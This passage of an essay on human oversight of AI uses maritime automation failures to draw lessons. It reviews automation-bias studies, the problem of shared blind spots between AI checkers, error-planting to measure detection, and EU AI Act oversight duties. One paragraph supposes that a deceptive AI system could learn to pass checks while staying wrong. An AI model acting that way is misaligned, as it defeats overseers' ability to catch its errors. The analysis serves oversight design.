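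A study of programmers provides better evidence about skills that people never learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers attempted two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately after the tasks, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

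The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when checking an AI's code. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored much better than those who had it write everything, but participants chose their own approach, so the first group may simply have been keener to learn. The quiz covered only one library and was given immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last or would close with ordinary work.

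In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would catch wrong advice when grading breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly and the very experienced ones 46%, so even the very experienced were wrong more than half the time.

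*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest, although everyone had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Both experiments used far more errors than a good system would make. People overseeing a good system would have less reason to be on their guard, so they might well do worse.

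### Five lessons and their support

The maritime findings suggest five practices for people who oversee AI. The evidence that the problems exist is generally better than the evidence that these practices fix them.

| Practice | Maritime evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an independent check | The Royal Majesty's alarm compared two positions with the same error; a second compass could expose the drift in Chan's experiment | Strong on how faults stay hidden; no estimate of accidents prevented |
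| Limit false alarms | Crews on many ships silence alarms unread | Strong that it happens; weak that fewer alarms improve responses |
| Practise unaided work | Skills in other fields fade without use; no study has tested the same merchant officers twice | Weak for navigators |
| Rehearse known faults | Crews on Aratere and Manawanui did not regain control in time; cadets without GPS had to ask how to carry on | Moderate that crews need it; untested as a remedy |
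| Measure detection | 15 of 50 people noticed the drifting compass; cruise ship engineers guessed 22 alarms an hour when there were 105 | Strong that guesses go wrong; weak on the true rate at sea |

Independence is the practice that organisations using AI can most easily get wrong, because the obvious way to check one AI system is with another. Suppose that a system makes an error in a share *e* of its outputs, that a share *s* of those errors also fools the checker, and that the checker misses a share *m* of the rest. Then

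undetected errors = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*].

If an AI system gets 2% of its outputs wrong (*e*) and a fully independent checker misses 10% of those errors (*m*), 0.2% of all outputs are errors that get past the checker. If the two systems share 30% of their blind spots (*s*), perhaps because they learned from the same data, the figure is 0.74%, nearly four times as high. On the Royal Majesty, *s* was 100% for the drift, so the alarm could not detect it.

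When AI errors are rare, most of a monitor's flags will be false alarms, as most ships' alarms are. An organisation should therefore count how many of each rule's flags lead someone to change something, and repair or remove the rules whose flags never do.

Unaided practice makes sense when a person may have to do the work alone, such as a doctor whose AI system is out of order. But the doctors in the Polish study worked unaided on about half their examinations. If the AI did cause the decline, regular practice did not prevent it, and the doctors needed feedback on what they were missing. Programmers who are still learning have a stronger reason to do some work by hand, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

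Overseers should rehearse with faults they have not seen before. Rehearsals should also cover the whole response, including who has the authority to stop the system and what happens to the work while it is off.

An organisation can measure detection by planting errors among real outputs. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 12 real ones, the best estimate is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, of which they missed eight. To know the detection rate to within 10 percentage points either way takes up to about

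1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

planted errors. The estimate is only as good as the plants. If they are easier to spot than real errors, it will be too flattering, and if there are too many, reviewers will start to look harder than they normally do. Someone also has to remove every planted error before it does harm.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit. Their makers must design them so that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

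- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 will not directly govern navigation equipment on ships, which comes under separate EU rules.

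The list covers most of the parts of competence that matter at sea, including recognising faults and taking over, but it deals only with what overseers are enabled to do. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many faults overseers catch, limit false alarms or maintain unaided skill. Makers have to test the system, but nobody has to test how the system and overseer perform together. Being enabled to act was not enough for the officers of Muros and Ovit, who held the certificates for their equipment and could have overridden it at any moment.

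Teaching people about automation bias may help a little. In the trial reported in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era*, people who had just watched a video about it noticed a fault more often but were hardly better at tracing it. The doctors in Pakistan had also had training, but wrong advice still misled many of them.

For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person adds a real check if both compare the images themselves, but if both only read the system's confidence score, the same error can mislead them both, as one false signal can mislead two GPS receivers.

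### Where the comparison fails

A ship has one true position, and an officer who doubts the GPS can check it against the seabed, the coast or the stars. Checking the depth on the echo sounder takes seconds. People can check some AI output independently too. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run tests on code, though only for the cases that somebody thought of. But if an employer rejects a job applicant on an AI system's recommendation, nobody will find out how that person would have done in the job. Planting errors does not help either, because it works only where somebody knows the right answer.

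AI may also be better at the task than its overseer. Bainbridge's argument that people cannot check decisions better than their own is weak for a ship's position, but it applies fully when the error is subtle and lies in the reasoning. An overseer might still check particular steps, or whether the conclusion fits known facts, but these checks offer much weaker protection than a depth reading.

Unlike a broken GPS receiver, a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so an overseer who asks for an explanation may become more convinced that the answer is right. Deliberate spoofing is a closer maritime parallel than the loose cable on the Royal Majesty, because someone has designed the false signal to look consistent. If an AI system might be deceptive, the check must also be out of its reach, so that it cannot learn to pass the check while still being wrong.

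AI systems can also change faster than ships' equipment. An officer may work with the same equipment for years and learn how it behaves, but a company can replace an AI model overnight, and what its overseers learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply. Aratere's new steering system posed a similar problem on a smaller scale.

In most waters, officers seldom see GPS fail, while users of many AI tools see mistakes every day and have good reason to keep checking. This difference will probably shrink as the tools improve, leaving their overseers much like an officer who makes thousands of position checks to find one fault.

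### Better tools or preserved skill

Some would say that the money spent on preserving human skill should go into better equipment and automatic checks instead. Much in the maritime record supports this view. A simple automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C would have caught the Royal Majesty's error within hours, without relying on anyone's vigilance. Most of the NTSB's recommendations after that accident concerned equipment.

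Colonoscopy gives the argument some numbers. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this gain and the Polish loss are both real, so that doctors find adenomas in 36.5% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before. If AI is available for a share *a* of examinations, patients are better off overall when

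36.5*a* + 22.4(1 − *a*) > 28.4,

or when *a* is more than about 43%. A hospital whose AI nearly always works could accept the loss of unaided skill and still find more adenomas. But the result depends on the gain. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and for doctors like them any loss of skill would be a pure cost.

Tools can also make the overseer's job easier without replacing the overseer. Christensen and colleagues tested AI models that use a camera image to choose a cautious manoeuvre while the operator prepares to take over. On 40 harbour scenes, the system chose better than simple rules based only on the positions of obstacles, and it kept the vessel further from fires. It also worked in a short trial on the water. Giving an operator an extra minute may help more than training them to react ten seconds faster, but 40 scenes are a small sample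 of what can go wrong in a harbour.

Better tools do not remove the need for skill, because somebody has to decide what to do when two systems disagree. An automatic comparison on the Royal Majesty would have shown the officers that the GPS and Loran-C positions were miles apart, but not which one was wrong. To find that out, they would have needed a depth, a radar range or a properly identified buoy. Automatic checks can do much of the work of noticing faults, which people do badly, but someone still has to diagnose the fault and take over, and that person will seldom have had to do either.

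An organisation has to choose which old skills to maintain, because maintaining all of them would be a poor use of training time. It could list the failures that would require a person to act, find out whether that person can act in the time available, and improve the training or redesign the system where they can't. An operator with 20 seconds to save a ship may be unable to do so however good the training, and in that case the ship needs a way to wait safely until the operator can act.
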